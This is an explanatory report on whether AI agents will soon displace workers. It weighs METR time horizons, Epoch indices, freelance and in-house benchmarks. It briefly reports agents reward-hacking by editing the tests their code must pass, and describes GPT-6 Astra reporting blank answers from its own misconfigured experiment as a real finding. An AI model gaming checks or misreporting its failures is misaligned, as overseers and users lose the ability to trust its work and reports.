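AI could spread faster than electricity did, despite Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison between the two. Factory owners had to buy motors and rearrange their buildings, whereas an AI agent can run on computers a firm already has. Its maker can also give every customer a better version on the same day. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion about nine months after its release.

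Agents can also help install themselves. Narayanan counts connecting models to existing systems among the main barriers to adoption, but much of that work is programming, which agents do comparatively well. An agent could write the code that connects it to a customer database, convert old records and draft new procedures for the staff. If agents can do this work, each improvement in them would also make them cheaper to adopt.

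Claude Code's revenue is weak evidence about other occupations, because programmers adopt new software unusually quickly and buying a tool doesn't necessarily replace workers. An agent also cannot settle who is liable for its mistakes or change the licensing rules for doctors. The case for near-term displacement is strongest in call centres and back offices, where managers can reorganise the work largely on their own authority.

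Employees of firms that adopt AI slowly may still lose their jobs if new firms built around agents take their employers' customers. Amodei writes that teams of a few people already run businesses with revenues of hundreds of millions of dollars. If adoption is faster this time, firms outside the software industry should move from trials to routine use within a year or two, and new firms should be able to grow with far fewer employees than the ones they replace.

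## Whether benchmark progress measures the ability to work alone

Much of the disagreement about benchmark scores concerns one graph, METR's plot of time horizons against model release dates. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the graph often suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The graph supports that claim only if METR's tasks resemble the work employers pay for and METR measures their difficulty well.

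### Why single benchmarks stop being informative

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. Suppose one model fails 4 tasks out of 100 and its successor fails 2. The successor may be slightly better or far better, but the benchmark has too few hard tasks left to show which. If a couple of the answer keys are wrong, even the ranking may be a result of those errors.

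Saturation also makes it hard to forecast from a single benchmark. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can predict how the models of 2035 will score, because nobody has yet built tests hard enough to challenge them.

Scores can also rise because developers train models specifically for the benchmarks. AI companies already buy practice environments for their models, and they can design these to resemble popular benchmarks. A model trained this way gets better at the tasks it practised, but its score then exaggerates how much it has improved at everything else. METR's measure has the same weakness. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a model's time horizon can rise a good deal if it gets a few of the longest tasks right, whether by luck or because its developer trained it on similar ones.

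Even an unsaturated test that no developer has trained for may mislead if, as sceptics object, its tasks are cleaner than real work.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, deals with saturation by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item-response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that can compare students who answered different questions. Epoch estimates each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones by finding the values that best fit all the known scores.

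This lets Epoch compare an old model that has no scores on the latest benchmarks with a new one that has none on the early ones, provided that enough models in between have scores on both. When a benchmark saturates, Epoch can add a harder one and keep the same scale.

In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. Epoch said Fable 5.2 had beaten the trend. Within about a week, Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

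Using a version of the index, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The public models' scores alone could also fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in pace, but Mowshowitz argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

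We can learn little about jobs from the index, because its points don't correspond to anything outside the benchmarks. Nobody can tell from the scores what work a model with 174 points can do that a model with 160 cannot. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but five points near the top of the index may be a larger or smaller improvement than five points lower down. If Lewis is right, we can't conclude from a straight line on Epoch's chart that AI is improving steadily, or from a bend that progress has sped up.

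### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR expresses capability in hours of human work, which are easier to interpret than points on an index. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, and times their work. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one slow worker less influence than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable measurement, it uses an expert's estimate.

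METR runs an AI agent on each task six times, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. A program marks each run as a success or a failure. Sometimes the agent gets a run marked as a success without doing the work, for example by editing the tests its code has to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches for it with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs before METR settles the scores.

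METR then fits a logistic curve, which describes how an agent's probability of success falls as tasks get longer:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *t* is the number of minutes a person needs for the task, and *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds. The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success, which are 1 when the agent succeeds half the time and 4 when it succeeds 80% of the time. The number *α* is higher for more capable agents. Each doubling of *t* subtracts *β* from the natural logarithm of the odds, so success declines faster when *β* is larger.

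To find the time horizon at any success rate *q*, METR reads off the task length at which the curve reaches that rate:

*t* = 2^[(*α* − log(*q* / (1 − *q*))) / *β*]

At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). For example, an agent with *α* = 4.94 and *β* = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of about 300 minutes (five hours). Its 80% horizon is only about an hour, and its chance of completing a ten-hour task is about 35%. This gap between horizons is realistic, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a retitled version of the original paper, found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons.

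### What a time horizon leaves out

The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, so, as METR points out, a five-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can run for five hours without help. Giving an agent many small tasks in a row does not lengthen its horizon either, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The human times also come from people who know little about the project, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. A contractor might take two hours to find and fix a fault in an unfamiliar program, while the employee who wrote the program could do it in 20 minutes. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do work that takes an experienced employee two hours.

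Most of the tasks also involve software. When METR applied its method to other fields in 2025, it found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, an agent with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of three to eight minutes on those screen-based tasks, though models have improved since then.

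METR also checked whether its tasks are too clean. It scored them from 0 to 16 for messiness, meaning features that make real work harder to specify or check. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. In a passage quoted in *the length of horizons*, METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict, but improved at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks. This supports the idea that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. However, *the length of horizons* points out that METR had no very messy tasks to test, so the evidence is weak.

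Automatic scoring adds a further bias. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result. For example, code can pass every test but be so badly organised that its maintainers would reject it.

### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025 METR reported that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a January 2026 revision of the tests, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, partly because some were confusing or easy to reward-hack. The new set has 228 tasks, including 31 that should take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. Only five of those 31 had been timed with people doing them, so the times for the rest are estimates.

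The new tasks left the long-run trend unchanged but made recent growth look faster:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Some individual horizons changed much more, even though the models were the same. GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly from the old ones in difficulty, so the measured pace of progress depends partly on which tasks the testers include.

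Models soon outgrew the new set too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a January forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could already do most of the longest tasks. Of 19 software engineering tasks that should take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, raised the forecast to more than 100 hours.

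By April the journalist Timothy B. Lee was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the chart might soon be obsolete. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 still had weaknesses that a longer horizon would not reveal. It occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise.

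Cotra also doubts that the time horizon means much for projects lasting several weeks. An hour spent debugging one failing test is hard to divide, because each step depends on what the programmer has just learned, but a month's project usually consists of smaller pieces that different people can do at the same time. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage others, dividing a project of any size and handing out the pieces. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. But if it worked for many projects, agents could take over year-long projects without having a year-long time horizon.

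### The judgment tasks

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The new tests include more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set.

The length of tasks that models can complete is still growing exponentially. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. That length is well above Cotra's January forecast and well below the one from March, though the comparison is loose because the tasks changed.

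Faisal gives the doubling time as about 3.6 months, so horizons would grow about tenfold in a year. *metr time horizons now 10x year* found the same rate early in 2026 and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, would take up a large share of AI companies' computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. Growth had not slowed by November. The 3.6-month figure is not clear evidence that growth has sped up either, because it lies between METR's January figures for models since 2023 and since 2024.

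Two of the new tests depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments. METR had used a similar dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September (METR, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, models were worse than people at rating the arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

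These tests matter because they come closer to measuring the part of a job that nobody has specified. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check immediately whether the model succeeded. There is no such check for the design of an AI evaluation. The designer has to decide which abilities are worth measuring, anticipate how a model might cheat, and avoid tasks that will be too easy in six months. Researchers may not discover a poor choice until they have run the evaluation on several models.

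Press accounts disagree about how badly the models did. Newsroom America also reports that Opus 5.5 and other new models reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgment. A design could be borderline acceptable without being useful to METR, so Newsroom America's account may be consistent with itself, but it still conflicts with Faisal's. On either account, METR could not yet hand this work to a model. If the "borderline" rating is right, models improved a lot in one year at a task that no program can score.

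Kapoor, whose scepticism about benchmarks was discussed earlier, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check.

The results support Narayanan's view that AI does best at work someone can specify precisely. But they come from two tests, both chosen for their relevance to AI research. Most office jobs don't involve designing evaluations or rating philosophical arguments, and many require less judgment than either task. A model that fails both tests might still handle most of the claims an insurance clerk processes.

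### Whether the measurements are sound

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) of the University of California, Berkeley, re-examined METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data. They then tested both methods on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. Their method predicted success better than the standard one on all 12 of their measures, though by small margins on some.

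They found that tasks taking a person two minutes and tasks taking 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, METR's assumption was close to correct. A model could therefore need much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's graph. This is an example of the unequal steps Lewis complained about.

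The flat stretch mainly affects older models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and for some of them the corrected horizon falls outside METR's original confidence interval. Current models have much longer horizons, but there could be another flat stretch among tasks that take days or weeks, where METR has had few tasks and mostly estimated times. A small improvement could then take the horizon from a week to a month. If difficulty instead rose steeply at that length, the horizon could seem to stall while models kept getting better.

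Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they assume for their analysis that METR's tasks are representative of real ones. Sceptics mainly object that the tasks are not representative. Nguyen and Fithian cite other studies in which the time a person would need was a poor predictor of AI success, both on questions about videos and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The same was true of the freelance projects described earlier, where success did not fall as projects got longer. In such fields, a time horizon is therefore of little use for predicting whether an AI will succeed.

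Their analysis also adds to the evidence that agents' failures are not random. If repeated runs were independent, an agent should either always succeed or always fail on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%. A 50% horizon therefore reflects which tasks an agent can do more than it reflects chance differences between runs. An employer could use this consistency by identifying the tasks the agent always gets right, but only if those tasks recur.

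METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are another source of error, because its calculations treat them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, accounted for failed attempts, small numbers of workers and guessed times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's timings were off by as much as workers typically differ from one another, horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of five hours could be anything from about two hours to more than 11.

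The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If METR overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, every model's horizon would double, but the time between doublings would stay the same. A bias that grows with task length would be more serious because it would distort the trend too. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks. If METR had, those tasks would look shorter than they would be for an average professional, and horizons would have grown faster than METR reports.

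Illegitimate successes could bias the trend the other way. A newer model has some chance of success on more of the long tasks, so it has more opportunities to reward-hack them, and with so few long tasks, each undetected case matters more. METR's manual reviews are therefore essential to the measurement, because only people who read what the agent did can tell a clever solution from a trick that the scoring program missed.

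The robust doubling time is useful for forecasting. An employer who wants to know whether an agent can do a particular day's work needs the agent's current time horizon on the employer's own tasks, which is less certain. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that horizons on benchmarks and in real workplaces differ enormously. Naam converted Epoch scores into METR horizons at 80% success and found them 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's.

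Part of this gap may come from the conversion. Naam's method gives the best models of early September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. But if METR's figure of a working week is a 50% horizon, and 80% horizons are still about five times shorter than 50% horizons, the 80% horizon in November would be about eight hours. Correcting for this would shrink the gap with OpenAI's data to about tenfold, which is still too large for METR's graph to be a direct measure of how much work AI can take over.

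Sceptics should expect faster displacement if METR's researchers start using evaluations designed by models about as often as they use one another's, especially if specialists in other fields come to rely on models' judgment in the same way. It would also be evidence against the sceptics' view if time horizons on messy tasks, scored by people, doubled as quickly as those on software tasks. People who expect displacement soon should push their dates back if software time horizons grow another tenfold by late 2027 but models remain borderline at designing evaluations, because progress on tasks that a program can check would then have done little to improve models at work that nobody can specify in advance.

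## How AI agents do on real paid and in-house work

Testers can test agents on something closer to real jobs by using work that a client has already paid for, or work that their own colleagues do. The Remote Labor Index, the source of the freelance projects mentioned earlier, uses paid work. Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks, and OpenAI publishes how often its agents finish the research tasks that employees give them. Agents still fail a large share of the work in all three cases, though success rates on the freelance projects and at OpenAI have at least doubled within a year.

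### Projects that clients had paid for

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, paying $41 a sample on average. They collected 550 projects and discarded those that were incomplete, needed contact with a client or came in file formats the judges couldn't open. The final 240, which include a few dozen from other sources, cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to do the job and the professional's finished work. The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on each project, although half the projects took 11.5 hours or less.

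Brand and Burnham describe some of the ten projects that the developers have made public. One was to make a 3D model and five short animations of a set of earbuds, working from photographs, which took a freelancer 60 hours. Another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments, which took 30 hours.

The developers left out work that requires talking to the client, such as customer service and tutoring, and work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also left out back-end programming, because judges could not easily assess it in a web browser. Leaving out programming probably lowers the score, since agents are comparatively good at it, while leaving out client work probably raises it, since agents may be worse at finding out what a client wants. The automation rate therefore describes how agents do on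 a varied set of projects, mostly with visual or audio results, that arrive with complete instructions. It doesn't estimate the share of all remote work that AI can do.

Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned job. The developers first tried detailed checklists but found that a piece of design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. This standard is useful for judging whether AI is good enough to replace a professional, but less useful for judging whether it is cheap enough, because it ignores clients who would accept worse work for a much lower price.

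Three judges assess each project, and the majority decides. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the page that hosts the public leaderboard, puts agreement between judges at 94.4%. Judges who rejected everything without looking would agree every time, and because almost every project fails, the figure doesn't show how well judges agree about the few pieces that come close.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

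At the index's launch in October 2025, the best agent, from the company Manus, passed 2.5% of projects. In early July 2026, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that Anthropic's Fable 5 had passed 16.1%, the first published figure for that model. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, judges could score only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety now gives its rate as 15.8%.

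| Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | About 38 |

The leaderboard gives no margins of error. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% intervals would be about 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and about 1% to 5% for Manus. The rise is much too large to be luck, but the order of the weaker agents is unreliable because a single project can change it.

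Some of the rise comes from a fairer test. The agents tested at launch could spend at most $30 on a project, and Brand and Burnham report that they also had only an hour and few of the programs they needed. By July each agent had up to 24 hours, a larger budget, a desktop full of professional software and a critic agent to review its drafts. More time and software alone had not helped much before then. Opus 4.5 had more of both than the launch agents and still passed under 4% of projects. The three models tested in July also scored quite differently under similar conditions, although Fable 5 had three times the budget. Better models probably explain much of the increase, but only testing an older model with a critic agent would show how much.

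### From broken files to plausible mistakes

Scale Labs sorted the failures of the launch agents by type. In 45.6% of failed projects the work was poor, sometimes "child-like", and in 35.7% it was incomplete, for example because a video stopped early. Technical faults such as corrupt or empty files affected 17.6%. In 14.8% the parts did not match, as when a house changed shape between views. The shares add up to more than 100% because a project can fail in several ways.

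The failures that the Center for AI Safety displayed in July are harder for a client to spot than an empty file. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone, which is pointed at both ends, instead of a rectangular one. The job called for a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring was far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, which was noticeable only on a closer look. GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, described earlier, was a worse case of the same problem. As agents improve, more of their failures will probably look like these, and the people who check their work will need more expertise to find the faults.

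Much of the difficulty comes from operating professional software through its windows and menus, but agents are getting better at this. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model, which is newer than any in the table, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. If trouble using software was holding agents back on the freelance projects, newer models should pass noticeably more of them.

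Agents did no worse on longer projects. Brand and Burnham suggest that the long hours in multimedia work go into many fiddly details, which take a person time but aren't necessarily hard to understand. For a firm deciding what to hand to an agent, the kind of work is therefore a better guide than its length. The launch agents' few successes were mostly in sound effects, logos, advertisements, report writing, data retrieval and separating vocals from music. Freelancers who live on such commissions could lose work even while the average success rate across all projects is still low.

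### When an AI marks the work

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge. This agent opened the professional's work and the AI's work in the appropriate programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The testers adjusted the judge's pass mark until it passed about 3% of the work from four earlier models, as human judges had. They then gave it work from two newer models.

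The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and people passed 8.33%. The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress, but it would be close to useless for checking quality. Even if it passed every project that people accepted, about two-thirds of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed would be unacceptable.

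This is partly because GPT-5.5 produced 15 bad pieces of work for every good one. A checker that rejected nearly 88% of the bad ones, the most the judge could have caught, would still pass more bad work than good. In the earlier example, a checker with a similar catch rate of 90% removed most of the errors made by an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. AI checking can make a fairly reliable agent very reliable, but it does little for an agent that usually fails.

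More worryingly, the judge's catch rate fell as the agents doing the work improved. It must have rejected about 97% or more of the earlier models' bad work, but the newer models' mistakes were apparently harder for it to detect. People who expect firms to get reliable work by adding a second agent are assuming that checkers will improve at least as fast as the agents they check, and in this test they didn't.

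### Why other work benchmarks give higher scores

In February 2026, when the best agent on the Remote Labor Index passed about 4% of projects, the best model on another benchmark of paid occupations did at least as well as a professional 74% of the time. That benchmark is OpenAI's GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States. Brand and Burnham compared both with APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor:

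| Benchmark | Where the tasks come from | Average human time | Who judges | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Past freelance projects | 29 hours | People, against a professional's work | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers, who wrote them for the test | 2 hours | An AI with a checklist | 30% |
| GDPval | Experts in 44 occupations, who wrote them for the test | 7 hours | People, against a professional's work | 74% |

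In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a possible client. The model receives the client's request and a price list, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and produces a spreadsheet. Experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work on 60% of GDPval tasks and called a tie on 14%, which together make up its 74%.

Models are better with text and spreadsheets than with video and 3D design, which accounts for much of the gap between GDPval and the freelance projects. GDPval also gives the model only the information it needs, whereas an account manager might first have to work out which of three price lists is current. APEX-Agents is messier, with duplicate files, half-finished projects and documents about unrelated clients. Its tasks are the shortest of the three, yet the best model passed only 30% of them. The tasks were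 also revised to make them hard for AI, so the mess may not be the only reason for the low pass rate.

The comparison is good evidence for the sceptics' first premise, because scores vary enormously with how cleanly the testers present the work. But GDPval's higher scores may be a better guide to office jobs than the Remote Labor Index, because far more people write reports and fill in spreadsheets than animate earbuds. Brand and Burnham expect that if models reached a perfect score on all three benchmarks, workers would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

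In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for a different reason, along with Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark that tries to cover the whole economy. Both choose their fields by share of GDP or from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Kan and colleagues think testers should instead concentrate on work valuable enough to justify using the best models. Their own benchmark, GDPx, omits government and real estate and includes chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. This is a reasonable way to find out what the strongest models are worth, but broad coverage matters more for estimating job losses, because most people work in ordinary occupations and a cheaper model may be enough to displace some of them.

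### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Freelance projects come with instructions written for an outsider, but an organisation's staff also have to know its habits and standards. Epoch AI has tested whether models can pick these up. In an earlier experiment, the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried handing his own tasks to AI, which failed all of them. He expected this to change by the end of the decade. Epoch then extended the idea to a collection of its regular work, the Epoch Automation Reports, which includes graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Epoch holds the models to the same standards as its employees.

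*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these standards on average. A score of 100% on a task would mean that Epoch could safely automate it. No task reached that score, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if a person had submitted it.

The models may have met the easier standards first, so a score of 65% doesn't mean they are two-thirds of the way to automating the work. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning one into a workable experiment. A partly correct result may also save little time, since an employee has to find and fix the errors.

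The clearest failure was a small pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra carried out on other AI models. Experimenters usually limit how many tokens (pieces of words) a model may use on each question, because tokens cost money. GPT-6 Astra set this limit too low, and in 22% of the runs the models being tested ran out of tokens before giving any answer.

GPT-6 Astra reported the blank answers as an important finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher would have raised the token limit and repeated the runs. A model that could answer every question correctly but ran out of tokens on 22% of them would score 78%, and GPT-6 Astra would have reported the shortfall as a lack of ability rather than a fault in the experiment.

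GPT-6 Astra had the technical skill to run the experiment, but it did not treat an odd result as a possible sign of its own error, as an experienced researcher would without being told. Someone who read only the conclusions would have had no reason to doubt them. Catching such a mistake takes the kind of context and judgment that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to keep people employed.

One counterexample from the same study is making a basic chart. Epoch removed this task because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. The models still can't produce more elaborate graphics well. When Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, the model included so much information that the result was hard to read, while Epoch's designer produced a simple chart.

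Removing the chart task also affects how to read the results. If Epoch drops each task that a model masters, the remaining tasks will always be ones models fail, however much work Epoch has automated. The number of tasks removed is therefore at least as informative as the average score.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November. None met Epoch's standard for its own employees, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. But Epoch is a single organisation that studies AI, and its employees do more open-ended research than most office workers. A similar test at an insurance office might include more tasks like the basic chart.

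### What OpenAI's own agents finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) has the advantage of using research tasks that employees gave agents in the course of their work, rather than tasks written for a test. OpenAI estimates that in October agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The odds of success rose quickly, from about 0.3 to about 0.85. If success falls with task length as steeply as in the earlier example of METR's formula, this rise corresponds to the time horizon doubling every four months, close to the 3.6 months on METR's own tests. The calculation is rough, partly because employees choose what to delegate. The figures understate the agents' improvement if employees gave them harder tasks as their confidence grew, and overstate it if employees learned to avoid the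 tasks that agents fail.

Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. The low figure is surprising because programming is supposed to be what agents do best, and a computer can check much of the result. This code has to work with many other systems and stay fast under heavy use, which may explain why it is harder to write than the code in most benchmarks. A manager who knew only that agents are good at programming could have assigned them work they usually fail at.

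In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it calls for some caution given the trouble with AI judges. However, judging who led a piece of work may be easier than judging whether it is good. Narayanan points out that 0% of the work had reached the highest level on Anthropic's scale, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task.

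### Naam's comparison and the objections to it

Naam relies on in-house figures like OpenAI's to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress greatly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam's ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, mentioned earlier, compare time horizons at 80% success, converted from Epoch scores, with in-house horizons for the same company's models. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots by more, with ratios of 111 and 114.

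Naam also compares the in-house horizons with the converted horizon of the best model from any company in early September, which was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies in-house horizons of about 12 minutes and nine minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* would predict, and that the gap is therefore widening.

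Critics have raised three objections. One is that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons. The conversion does seem to overestimate them, as the previous section showed, and correcting it would leave a roughly tenfold gap at OpenAI.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, explaining that Anthropic hasn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI's figures. Naam also complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from a report on how much the company's models speed up its research. A large Anthropic lead would weaken Naam's conclusions about the whole industry, but it wouldn't affect the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's models with OpenAI's own records.

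The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Employees may give agents some tasks that nobody could finish as described, perhaps because a file is missing or the agent lacks permission to open it. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. Even a few of them can greatly reduce an 80% horizon. The agent in the earlier example has a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. If 15% of its tasks were impossible, it would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall, which it could do only if they took a person about 12 minutes or less. Its 80% horizon would fall by four-fifths, though the agent would be just as capable as before. If more than 20% of its tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

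The 50% horizon is safer to compare, since in the same example it falls only from five hours to a little over three. OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon at work was probably no more than about three hours. In METR's tests, GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon was about a working week, which is still more than ten times as long. This comparison doesn't depend on converting Epoch scores, though OpenAI's employees may have used several models.

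Naam is therefore right that benchmark horizons are much longer than those at work, but the ratios of 33 and 41 probably exaggerate the difference. The claim that real progress is slow is less well supported. The success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, even if the 80% horizon barely moved from June to October. Both can be true if agents are quickly getting better at work they used to fail about half the time or more, while some failures persist and keep them unreliable even on short tasks. Some of these persistent failures may be on impossible tasks. They still matter to employers, because a good employee asks for a missing file, while an agent that carries on without it wastes people's time.

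### Results that would change each side's forecast

An automation rate above 50% on the Remote Labor Index would be the strongest evidence against sceptics who rely mainly on brittleness, provided that humans judged the work and there wasn't a large share of failures that only an expert could detect. It would mean that agents were producing professional work in many fields that have little to do with programming. The evidence would be even stronger if the index added projects in which the agent had to question the client, a part of the job it currently leaves out.

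Narayanan expects people to keep the loosely defined work between tasks. He says many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. Evidence against his view would have to cover whole projects. OpenAI could provide some by reporting that agents took most month-long projects from a rough idea to a usable result, and that its teams therefore needed fewer people.

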